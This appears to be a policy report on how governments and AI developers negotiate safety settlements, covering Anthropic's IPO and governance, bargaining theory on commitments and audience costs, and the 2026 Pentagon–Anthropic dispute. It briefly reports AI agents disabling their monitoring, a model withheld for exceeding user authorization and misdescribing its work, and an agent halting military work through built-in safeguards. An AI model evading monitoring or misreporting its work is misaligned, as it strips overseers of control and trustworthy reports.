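Anthropic was a public benefit corporation before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, so the sale did not change its directors' basic duty to balance shareholders' interests, the company's mission and the interests of the people its conduct affects. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* explains that the law protects directors from liability if they make an informed, disinterested decision that considers all three. They can therefore defend either accepting or refusing an expensive settlement. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

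The stock market listing made it easier for shareholders to sue over this balance. Delaware requires them to own 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* expects a valuation of $1.5 trillion, at which 2% of Anthropic would cost $30 billion. Many investors can reach $2 million, and smaller ones can combine their holdings. Few courts have ruled on such companies, so nobody knows how easily a suit would succeed.

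As a listed company, Anthropic now also has to publish its results every quarter, and investors can sue if it misleads them about something important, so it could not easily keep a costly settlement secret. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that the prospectus had nearly 100 pages of risk factors, including a warning that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. Anthropic also warned that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* That warning should help it answer a shareholder who complains about an expensive safety deal.

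Governments can use the prospectus to estimate what Anthropic would agree to. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would not slow down unless the whole industry did. On his reading, Anthropic also expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI helps build the next generation of models, so a regulator that demanded a ban on such work should expect a refusal. Statements in the prospectus are more credible than the same claims made in private talks, because misleading investors is illegal. But Mowshowitz also thought that the prospectus understated how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety, so the company may agree to more than the document suggests.

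Investors have few votes with which to block a deal. A single share belonging to the founders carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, and the shares meant for strategic partners normally carry none. Investors can withhold money, though, and would probably object most to an open-ended suspension or a demand that the company give up profits, like the one Bonta is making of OpenAI. The threat to withhold money is weak at Anthropic for now, because the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

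### Lawyers, suppliers and customers

A company's lawyers can only advise, but few chief executives would sign a settlement that their lawyers called reckless. Lawyers are likely to resist admissions of fault and the broad release of logs, because the company's other opponents can use both against it. Bonta's lawsuit, for example, cites OpenAI's own reports that agents had disabled their monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT.

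Securities rules can also hinder a settlement. In October, Anthropic declined to answer questions from the Los Angeles Times, citing quiet-period rules, which limit what a company may say while preparing to sell shares. If an incident happened during a quiet period, lawyers might object to a public apology or promise that they would accept a few months later.

Chip and cloud suppliers have no vote on a settlement as suppliers, but their contracts affect what a developer can afford. Anthropic's prospectus named computing contracts totalling roughly $637 billion, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). If a developer has to keep paying such bills while its model is suspended, an open-ended suspension is much riskier for it than a fine of known size. A cloud company that owns the data centre may also have a formal veto over inspections, because inspectors may need its permission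 to enter, and it has other customers' data to protect.

Some suppliers have a stake in the developer's survival. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to help finance it, and bought about $1 billion of its shares. Google bought about $10 billion of shares and may have to provide another $10 billion in financing. Both would lose money if a government banned Anthropic's models, so they would probably press for a settlement.

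Large customers can leave, though they have no formal veto. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers paying at least $100,000 a year in September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier, so few of them could stop a deal alone. Many would object to the sudden withdrawal of a model they use, or to inspectors reading logs that contain their data. Mowshowitz lists data-retention issues with Anthropic's Fable model among the reasons for the company's slower growth in the third quarter, which suggests that Anthropic could lose business if a settlement required it to store customers' records for longer. A government that is also a customer may want looser limits, as the Pentagon did in its dispute over Anthropic's red lines, which the next section covers.

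### The people who have to carry it out

Employees have no vote on a settlement, but they can refuse the work, resign or tell the public. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google then announced that it would let the contract lapse in 2019. This cost Google little revenue and was easier than breaking the contract.

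In November 2023, OpenAI's employees overturned a decision that the board had the legal right to make. The board had dismissed Sam Altman, reportedly because he had misled its members. More than 700 people, about 95% of the staff, signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, and he was back within five days.

But the employees were not defending stricter safety rules. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, several of the most safety-minded employees appear not to have signed. One was Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on controlling superhuman AI. He resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had come second to new products. A government that wants strict terms therefore can't count on the whole staff's support, and employees who own shares may oppose a long pause as firmly as investors do.

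Safety staff had more success in September 2026. OpenAI announced on the 28th that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in staying within what users authorized and in how it described its work to them, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns.

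This is good evidence that researchers can stop a release, but OpenAI had fairly little to lose by stopping this one. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, as RedState's *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026) notes, so it still had a new product to sell. Whatever the researchers' motives, the timing was also convenient for OpenAI to show that it could police itself. The announcement came a day before AI executives signed the voluntary White House Accord, which relies partly on oversight by company boards, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026).

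Within days, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* recounts that OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organization.

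The researchers gave a different account. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni denied leaking intellectual property. In a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the three said they feared the company's statements about the dismissals would discourage their former colleagues from speaking up.

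OpenAI has not published the evidence that would show who is right, but either account would affect any settlement that includes an outside audit. The company will insist on controlling what its employees tell the auditor if its account is correct, while employees may be too frightened to say much if the researchers are right. The settlement should therefore state what employees may share and protect them from dismissal for sharing it.

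Other researchers left by choice. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after about four months and warned in September that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Senator Bernie Sanders cited the warning when he invited colleagues to a private briefing. RedState, a conservative site, reported that a communications firm with ties to the AI-safety movement was working with Coxon, who had denied having such help. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports.

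A company can replace one researcher, so a single resignation does not block a deal. But a departing researcher can tell legislators what the company would rather keep private and make it harder to recruit people with rare skills. Wang and 1,385 others signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. Wang guessed that they made up 8–10% of the staff at the leading laboratories, far below the 95% of OpenAI staff who brought Altman back.

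### Can a company bind itself with a safety framework?

Several developers publish safety frameworks that set out what they will do before training or releasing a dangerous model. These frameworks can shrink a company's win-set by ruling out lenient deals. Suppose a developer withdraws a model after an incident, and a government agency that depends on the model wants it back. The agency will wait at most 40 days before it switches to a rival. The developer would rather lose the agency than restore the model after less than 20 days of testing. Any period from 20 to 40 days would suit both, but the developer's published framework requires 50, so no deal is possible if the developer cannot change the framework.

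Suppose instead that the developer can change the framework, but the resulting bad press, resignations and lawsuits would be as bad for it as losing 15 days of testing. It will then accept any period of at least 20 + 15 = 35 days, so a deal between 35 and 40 days is possible again. The framework has raised the developer's minimum by only 15 days, even though the written rule is 30 days stricter. If the damage were equivalent to losing 25 days, the minimum would be 45 days and the agency would leave. How much a framework constrains a company therefore depends on how much amending it would harm the company.

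On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. It had just found that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the framework's critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI argued that the text, most of which dates from 2023, no longer fitted its systems. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also paused some training and introduced monitoring that needs about 20% more computing power.

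The precautions were expensive, and the old text may well have been out of date. But OpenAI announced the rewrite just as the threshold was about to matter, and it released GPT-6 Astra in September. A government that had relied on the old framework could not have held the company to it. Outsiders also disagree with OpenAI about who applies the rules. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, while OpenAI says the team remains.

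Outsiders can make frameworks more binding by adding consequences for ignoring them. In his complaint, Bonta accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards. If he wins, a developer could be liable for breaking a safety promise that no law required it to make. It would still be free to amend the promise openly first. California's memorandum does not list changes to the framework among those that need advance notice, although OpenAI's safety committee can still halt a release that a looser framework would allow.

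### Do founders need anyone's approval?

All this may matter little in a company whose founders control the votes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* gives the example of Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholder activists who tried to raise the issue at annual meetings. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta's votes, so he could ignore those shareholders for as long as he liked. Meta's likely losses in court probably explain the settlement better than any theory of ratification.

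Anthropic's founders have less freedom. Seven of them share control of the 50.1% vote and decide by majority, so its chief executive, Dario Amodei, needs at least three others to agree with him. An independent trust elects most of the board and can replace those directors, but it cannot dismiss Amodei directly. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees support them, which would give employees a formal role that Meta's employees lack.

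Under the two-level model, founders who need nobody's approval should also reach deals more easily but on worse terms, like the dictatorships Putnam mentioned. Comparing settlements at founder-controlled and ordinary companies could test this, though differences in what each company had done would make the comparison difficult.

Even a founder who holds every vote needs engineers to build the safeguards and researchers to help the auditors. OpenAI's board had full legal control when it dismissed Altman, and it still had to give way to its staff. But most employees will put up with a settlement they dislike, and their resistance usually makes a deal harder to carry out without preventing it. A government negotiating with a company like Meta would therefore learn more by estimating what the founder would lose without a deal than by listing who must approve one. With OpenAI, it should find out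 early which terms the safety committee would refuse.

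## Do public threats and red lines help, or do they trap those who make them?

A negotiator who has no strict parliament or safety committee to point to can still create a constraint by making a promise that would be damaging to break. Thomas Schelling called this a commitment. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he gave the example of a house that is worth $20,000 to one buyer and $16,000 to anyone else, so any price in between would suit both the buyer and the owner. Suppose the buyer makes a binding bet with a third person that he will lose $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. Once the owner learns of the bet, the owner can do no better than sell for $16,000, because nobody else will pay more.

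The tactic works only if the owner hears of the bet in time and believes the buyer cannot get out of it. If the owner has already made a similar bet never to accept less than $20,000, there will be no sale. Schelling also pointed out that when a promise is vague, the other side can offer the person who made it a way out by suggesting a reading under which he has kept his word.

A red line, a limit that a party publicly says it will not cross, is a commitment of this kind. A government might rule out any deal without an outside audit, and a developer might rule out certain uses of its models.

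### Threats that are costly to abandon

Leaders' supporters may punish them for making a public threat or promise and then backing down. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost, and Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, built a model of crises around it.

Suppose a government threatens to ban a developer's model unless the developer accepts an audit. The government's own agencies use the model, so the government would lose 15 units by carrying out the ban. If it would lose 10 with voters by backing down, it will back down when the developer refuses, because 10 is less than 15. The developer can work this out, so it refuses, and the government loses 10 without getting the audit. If the government would lose 20 by backing down, it will carry out the ban if the developer refuses. A developer that prefers an audit to a ban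 will then give in, and the government loses nothing.

But the government cannot be sure what the developer prefers. If the developer refuses anyway, the government has to impose a ban that it never wanted. Suppose the audit is worth 30 to the government and the developer accepts it with probability *p*. On average, the threat gains the government:

30*p* − 15(1 − *p*) = 45*p* − 15

This is positive only when *p* is above one third. Below that, the government would do better to say nothing, even though its threat is entirely credible.

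In Fearon's model, the penalty for backing down grows for as long as the public confrontation lasts. If it grew by 2 points a day in the example, the government could still back down in the first week, but from the eighth day the penalty would be at least 16 points and the government would prefer the ban. The developer's penalty may be growing too, so a long confrontation can reach a point where neither side will back down. Before that point, each side learns something from the other's refusal to back down. Fearon concluded that the side whose audience punishes backing down more heavily is less likely to do it, and he expected this to help democracies.

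In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), Fearon distinguished two ways for leaders to show determination. They tie their hands when they do something that will hurt them only if they back down, such as making a public threat. They sink costs when they spend resources immediately, whatever happens later, as a state does when it mobilizes its army. He found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes a fight more likely, because they lose nothing if the threat succeeds.

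Some measures signal resolve and also make a threat easier to carry out. If a government pays a second AI supplier to get ready before threatening to ban the first, it can't recover that money, but it would lose less from the ban. If it would lose 10 by backing down, reducing its loss from the ban from 15 to 8 makes the threat credible.

### When both sides commit

In the suspension example at the beginning, the government would accept any suspension of at least 20 days, and the developer would accept any of up to 50. Suppose that before the talks, the government promises voters a suspension of at least 45 days and the developer promises its investors no more than 25. Breaking its promise would be as bad for the government as a suspension 20 days shorter, and as bad for the developer as one 20 days longer. Going to court would break neither promise.

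The government will now accept a suspension of less than 45 days only if the deal is still worth 20 to it after the penalty, so it needs at least 40 days. The developer will agree to more than 25 days only if the suspension and the penalty together come to at most 50, so it will accept at most 30 days. No deal satisfies both, so they go to court.

If breaking a promise were only as bad as 10 days, deals of 30 to 40 days would still be possible, but both sides would break their promises and suffer for it.

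Each side still has a reason to make its promise. If only the government had made one, with a penalty of 20, the possible deals would run from 40 to 50 days, which is much better for the government than 20 to 50. In *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* (2005), Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar found that two negotiators who face similar penalties are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by making a high public demand whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. Leventoğlu and Tarar see this as one reason negotiators meet in secret.

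### Why a private threat can work better

A public threat also makes it harder for the other side to give in, because that side has an audience too. Shuhei Kurizaki's *Efficient Secrecy* (2007) showed that a private threat can sometimes win the same concession with less risk of a fight.

A public threat can fail even when it is more credible than a private one. Suppose the developer would lose 30 by accepting the audit, another 15 with its staff and customers if it were seen to give in, and 40 from a ban. If the government makes its threat in private, the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that the government means it. The developer then expects to lose 32 on average by refusing and 30 by accepting, so it accepts. If the government makes the threat in public and thereby convinces the developer that refusing will certainly lead to a ban, the developer expects to lose 40 by refusing and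 45 by accepting, so it refuses.

A private threat, however, does not make the government any more determined to carry it out. If the developer put the chance of a ban at 50%, it would lose only 20 on average by refusing, so it would ignore the threat. Private threats therefore suit a government that the developer already takes seriously.

### Do audiences really punish leaders who back down?

In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz used survey experiments to test whether leaders lose public approval when they make a threat and don't carry it out. He asked more than 1,000 American adults about a country that invades its neighbour. Some read that the US president stayed out of it, and others that the president threatened to push the invaders back by force and then did nothing. About a third disapproved of the president who stayed out, and about half of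 the one who made the empty threat, a difference of 16 percentage points. The invasion succeeded and American troops stayed at home in both versions, so the broken threat accounts for the difference. Politically active people reacted especially strongly.

It is less clear that leaders can control the size of the penalty for backing down. Trager points out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz found a larger penalty once fighting had begun, but no sign that a show of force beforehand increased it. This fits poorly with Fearon's model, in which leaders raise the penalty step by step before any fighting.

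In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard examined crises since 1945 and found hardly any in which audience costs mattered. Leaders thought it imprudent to make threats that left them no way out. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether it matched what the leader had said earlier, and they cared about national honour whether or not anyone had made a threat. Marc Trachtenberg (2012) examined a dozen great-power crises and found no evidence of audience costs.

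Both sets of findings could be correct. If leaders know that voters will punish an empty threat, they will avoid making one, and historians will rarely find a leader who was punished. But in the theory, leaders run this risk on purpose to make their threats credible, and archival evidence suggests that they seldom do. The experiments show that the penalty exists, but they don't show that it decides crises.

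The penalty for backing down from a public threat, known as an audience cost, also matters less if backing down once would end the dispute. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018), which estimates these costs from a model of repeated crises, notes that a country will accept a large one today only if it expects the peace to last. Similarly, a developer that expects the same government to return next year with a bigger demand has little reason to accept the embarrassment of backing down now.

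### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic three days to change its terms or face punishment. The dispute was over terms of use, and no AI system had harmed anyone. The report includes it because it is a well-documented ultimatum from a government to a developer, and the negotiators' emails ended up in court.

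The case is good evidence about deadlines, threats and public positions, which would work in much the same way after an incident, but it is poor evidence about disclosure or compensation. The Pentagon was Anthropic's customer, so it could punish the company by refusing to buy. Australia could not have punished OpenAI in the same way over the Medicare breach. Anthropic and the Pentagon also knew from the start what they disagreed about, whereas the facts keep changing for weeks after an incident, so a red line drawn in the first few days is riskier.

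American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and these two bans became the company's red lines. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model or enforce the terms by technical means.

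In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two red lines. From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft contract language in a tone that Lin called respectful. Meanwhile, on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract allow any lawful use.

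### What each side wanted

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The US government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to obey the law would therefore not prevent the surveillance he feared. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital for defence, but he thought current models were too unreliable to run them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, and said it had not accepted.

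The Pentagon held that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Michael told Defense One (2026) about an AI agent that suddenly stopped working during military use because of safeguards its maker had built in. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that the two sides had argued over Golden Dome, a planned missile defence programme that would put American weapons in space. Michael also told the court that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to telephone for permission in real time whenever it needed an exception to a red line.

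Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made the Pentagon's general argument that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations that depend on it. This objection is serious for missiles, because nobody could wait for a phone call to the supplier. It is much weaker for surveillance, because analysing Americans' browsing records rarely has to happen within seconds. Surveillance was the issue that divided the two sides at the end.

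### The ultimatum

Amodei and Hegseth met at the Pentagon on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's abilities and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until about five o'clock on Friday, 27 February, to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its contractors and other agencies. That label is meant for companies through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei later pointed out that Hegseth was treating Claude as a danger to national security in the first threat and as essential to it in the second.

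The Pentagon made its threat public and prepared to carry it out. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, announced the deadline on social media and said no company would dictate terms to the military, according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026). The Pentagon also asked Boeing, Lockheed Martin and other contractors how much they relied on Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic says Pentagon's "final offer" is unacceptable* (2026).

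That offer reached Anthropic overnight, before the last full day of talks. Michael told CBS News that the Pentagon would acknowledge in writing the federal laws restricting military surveillance of Americans and its own policies on autonomous weapons. It had also invited Anthropic to join its AI ethics board. Anthropic replied that the wording would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will. On 26 February Amodei said publicly that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree, and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Michael called him a liar with a God complex.

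The two sides nevertheless came closer on the final day. Anthropic heard on Friday morning that Hegseth's team was ready to make a key concession, according to The Decoder's summary of an article in The Atlantic. Michael told Bloomberg that he was open to more talks until the deadline, which Quartz called a sharp change of tone.

*How talks between Anthropic and the Defense Dept. fell apart*, by Frenkel, Metz and Barnes, gives the fullest account of the last hours, based on interviews with a dozen people. At 3.47 pm President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He had told Hegseth about the post that morning. The negotiators kept talking after it went up. Michael wanted Claude to be available for collecting and analysing commercial data on Americans in bulk, such as their locations and web browsing. Anthropic would let the National Security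 Agency use Claude on classified material gathered under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but it wanted a legally binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on the commercial data.

Michael asked to speak to Amodei, and Anthropic's executives told him that Amodei was in a meeting and needed more time. The deadline passed. At 5.14 pm Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

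### OpenAI's rival deal

Michael had an alternative ready. Sam Altman had called him on 25 February, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum, and within a day OpenAI and the Pentagon had drafted a framework. They completed the deal at about 10 p.m. on the day of the deadline.

OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had refused. In return, Frenkel and colleagues report, OpenAI got the right to build technical guardrails into its systems to uphold its own safety principles. According to The Decoder, OpenAI says the deal excludes mass surveillance and direct control of autonomous weapons.

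This resembles Schelling's description of a way out of a commitment. Hegseth could say that he had conceded nothing, because the contract contained his phrase, and OpenAI could say that it had kept limits much like Anthropic's. But OpenAI's limits may be weaker. Anthropic had wanted a legally enforceable promise, and Amodei dismissed the safety layer in OpenAI's deal as theatre in a message to his staff. Technical guardrails do have an advantage over a contract, because they can work even when the developer cannot see what its customer is doing.

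Hegseth could have stopped at changing suppliers. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the solution to such a disagreement was to cancel the contract, and that going after the whole company was a further escalation. Talks continued after the escalation. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close here".

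### The lawsuits

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The courts have so far reached opposite results.

In California, Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, and on 27 August ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. Lin saw no sign that officials truly feared sabotage. The Pentagon had kept negotiating, and in April the White House held talks with Anthropic about working together on its new Mythos model. The ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

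In April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court weighed the financial harm to one company against making the military keep an unwanted supplier during a war, according to the order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On 25 September, it upheld the designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that the majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but thought the law depended on what the company did, not why. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would add more to block uses the Pentagon considered essential.

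The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought openly enforcing restrictions was not the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Lin had also found that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model first. The majority worried about what Anthropic might build into a model before delivery. How much the tests would catch therefore matters, but the government's record did not discuss it.

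On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). A week later, 17 former national security officials backed the request, arguing that the Pentagon had decided first and found its reasons afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because the court has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

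In early December 2026, the request was apparently still pending. Meanwhile, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors did for it, but it could not stop those contractors from using Claude for other customers. The rest of the federal government could buy from Anthropic.

### Did audience costs cause the breakdown?

Both sides had made public promises that would have been embarrassing to break. Amodei had called for "bright red lines" in a January essay, and Hegseth and Parnell had promised that the Pentagon would not let a company limit it. Anthropic also gained public support by refusing. The D.C. Circuit's April order cites a message in which Amodei told staff that the public saw them as heroes and that Anthropic's app had reached second place in the App Store. According to Pirate Wires, Michael believed that Anthropic had leaked the talks to attract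 researchers from OpenAI and consumers who dislike Trump.

But Anthropic had defended the same two limits in private emails since December, before the dispute was in the news, so its public statements did not create them. The Pentagon also acted as if it could still compromise without heavy punishment. It offered concessions after Parnell's announcement, accepted OpenAI's guardrails on the day of the deadline, and sent Anthropic a new draft five days after Hegseth had called his decision final.

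Publicity explains the punishment better than it explains the failure to agree. Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk before the talks became public, and Trump and Hegseth acted the day after Amodei's statement. Kurizaki's model offers a reason, which is that once Amodei had refused publicly, an extension or a quiet change of supplier might have looked like a defeat for the Pentagon. The D.C. Circuit's majority said it had no quarrel with Lin's conclusions in the other case, so its ruling does not contradict this account of the motive.

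### Outside options and misjudged resolve

The Pentagon's outside option improved during the final week. In mid-February an official had told Axios, in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), that replacing Claude quickly would be hard because rival models were "just behind" in specialized government work. Claude was then the only model in use on classified systems, and Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, describes how alarmed defence leaders were when they realized how much they depended on it. By the deadline, Elon Musk's company xAI had signed a contract for classified work and OpenAI had agreed on a framework. Losing Claude would now hurt the Pentagon less, which made Hegseth's threat more credible, as in the example where a second supplier cuts the cost of a ban from 15 to 8.

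Anthropic could also afford to walk away from a $200 million contract, but the designation was harder to afford. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it, and it told the court that the measures might cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Amodei (2026), however, wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the formal letter left the vast majority of customers unaffected, because it covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts.

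Neither side made the last concession because both had good alternatives. This does not explain why Michael was still seeking a deal on 4 March, when he already had one with OpenAI, unless the Pentagon wanted Claude as well.

Anthropic may have misjudged how firm the deadline was. It said on 26 February that it expected further negotiations, and its executives thought on Friday that a compromise was a few words away. Amodei was in a meeting when Michael asked for him minutes before the deadline. Anthropic had some reason to expect more time, since the two threats contradicted each other and the Pentagon depended on its product. Hegseth had said that other suppliers were available, but he would have said so whether or not it was true, and there is no sign that Anthropic knew how far the talks with OpenAI had progressed.

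The Pentagon had less excuse for misreading Anthropic. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which a company desperate to keep the contract would be unlikely to do. Hegseth may have believed that a much larger threat would change Anthropic's answer, but neither side has published the internal discussions that would show what it expected.

OpenAI's deal is probably the best explanation of why the Pentagon let the talks lapse, and Anthropic's misjudgement helps to explain why it was still arguing over wording when the talks ended. Distrust also played a part, because Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude and so had no way to check a promise about commercial data. The commitment problem, one of Fearon's three explanations, fits that last disagreement well. Frenkel and colleagues put more weight on personal dislike among the negotiators, which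 none of the models includes.

Publicity may also have spoiled the second chance. On 4 March, the day of Michael's hopeful email, The Information published a message from Amodei to his staff, in which he said that much of what the Pentagon and OpenAI were saying was "just straight up lies". Once the message was public, Michael would have had to sign a contract with a man who had just called his department dishonest. Anthropic went to court five days later, and the D.C. Circuit later quoted Amodei's words as evidence of how far the relationship had deteriorated.

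## What changes when many parties must agree?

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI because it needed only one willing supplier. A government that wants common safety rules for the AI industry has a harder task because it needs many companies to agree, and any of them may refuse.

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis studied changes that need the consent of several people or bodies, which he called veto players. Adding a veto player never enlarges the set of changes that everybody would accept, and may shrink it.

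Suppose a government proposes outside audits of six AI companies, with strictness measured from 0 (no audit) to 100 (the auditor sees everything). The strictest audits the companies would accept are 80, 70, 60, 50, 40 and 20. If all six must agree, the strictest possible deal is 20, even though five of them would accept at least 40. Adding a seventh company with a limit of 90 would not change this, but adding one with a limit of 10 would lower the strictest possible deal to 10. The number of companies therefore matters less than the limit of the most reluctant one.

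The government could leave out the company that will accept only 20. The other five could then agree on 40, but they would be competing with a rival that pays for no audit. If this lowered the most each would accept by 10 points, they would agree on only 30, which is still stricter than 20. If it lowered their limits by 25 points, they would agree on only 15, and the government might do better with all six at 20. Even the deal at 30 has a flaw, because it exempts the company that most wanted to avoid the audit.

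The government could instead offer the reluctant company something, such as a contract, in return for accepting a stricter audit. But the other companies would then have a reason to pretend to be reluctant too.

### Bargaining by majority

A legislature can act without everyone's consent. In *Bargaining in Legislatures* (1989), David Baron and John Ferejohn modelled how members divide benefits when a majority is enough. Suppose five legislators have 100 points to share. A lottery picks one of them to propose a division, and all five vote on it. If the proposal fails, the lottery picks again.

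If nobody minds waiting, each member can expect 20 points on average from another round, so each will vote for any proposal that gives them at least 20. The proposer needs only two more votes, so she offers 20 points each to two colleagues, gives the other two nothing and keeps 60. If the vote had to be unanimous, she would have to give 20 to each of her four colleagues and keep only 20.

A majority can therefore ignore the people who are hardest to satisfy. Companies have no vote in Congress, so a law could impose an audit of 60 on a company that would volunteer for only 20. But Congress has its own veto players. A federal law needs the approval of the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president, and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a presidential veto.

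### Why companies volunteer

A company may accept voluntary rules because it fears a law. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled firms that regulate themselves to prevent political action. Campaigning for a law is expensive, so if firms deal with part of the problem voluntarily, the public has less to gain from campaigning and may not do it.

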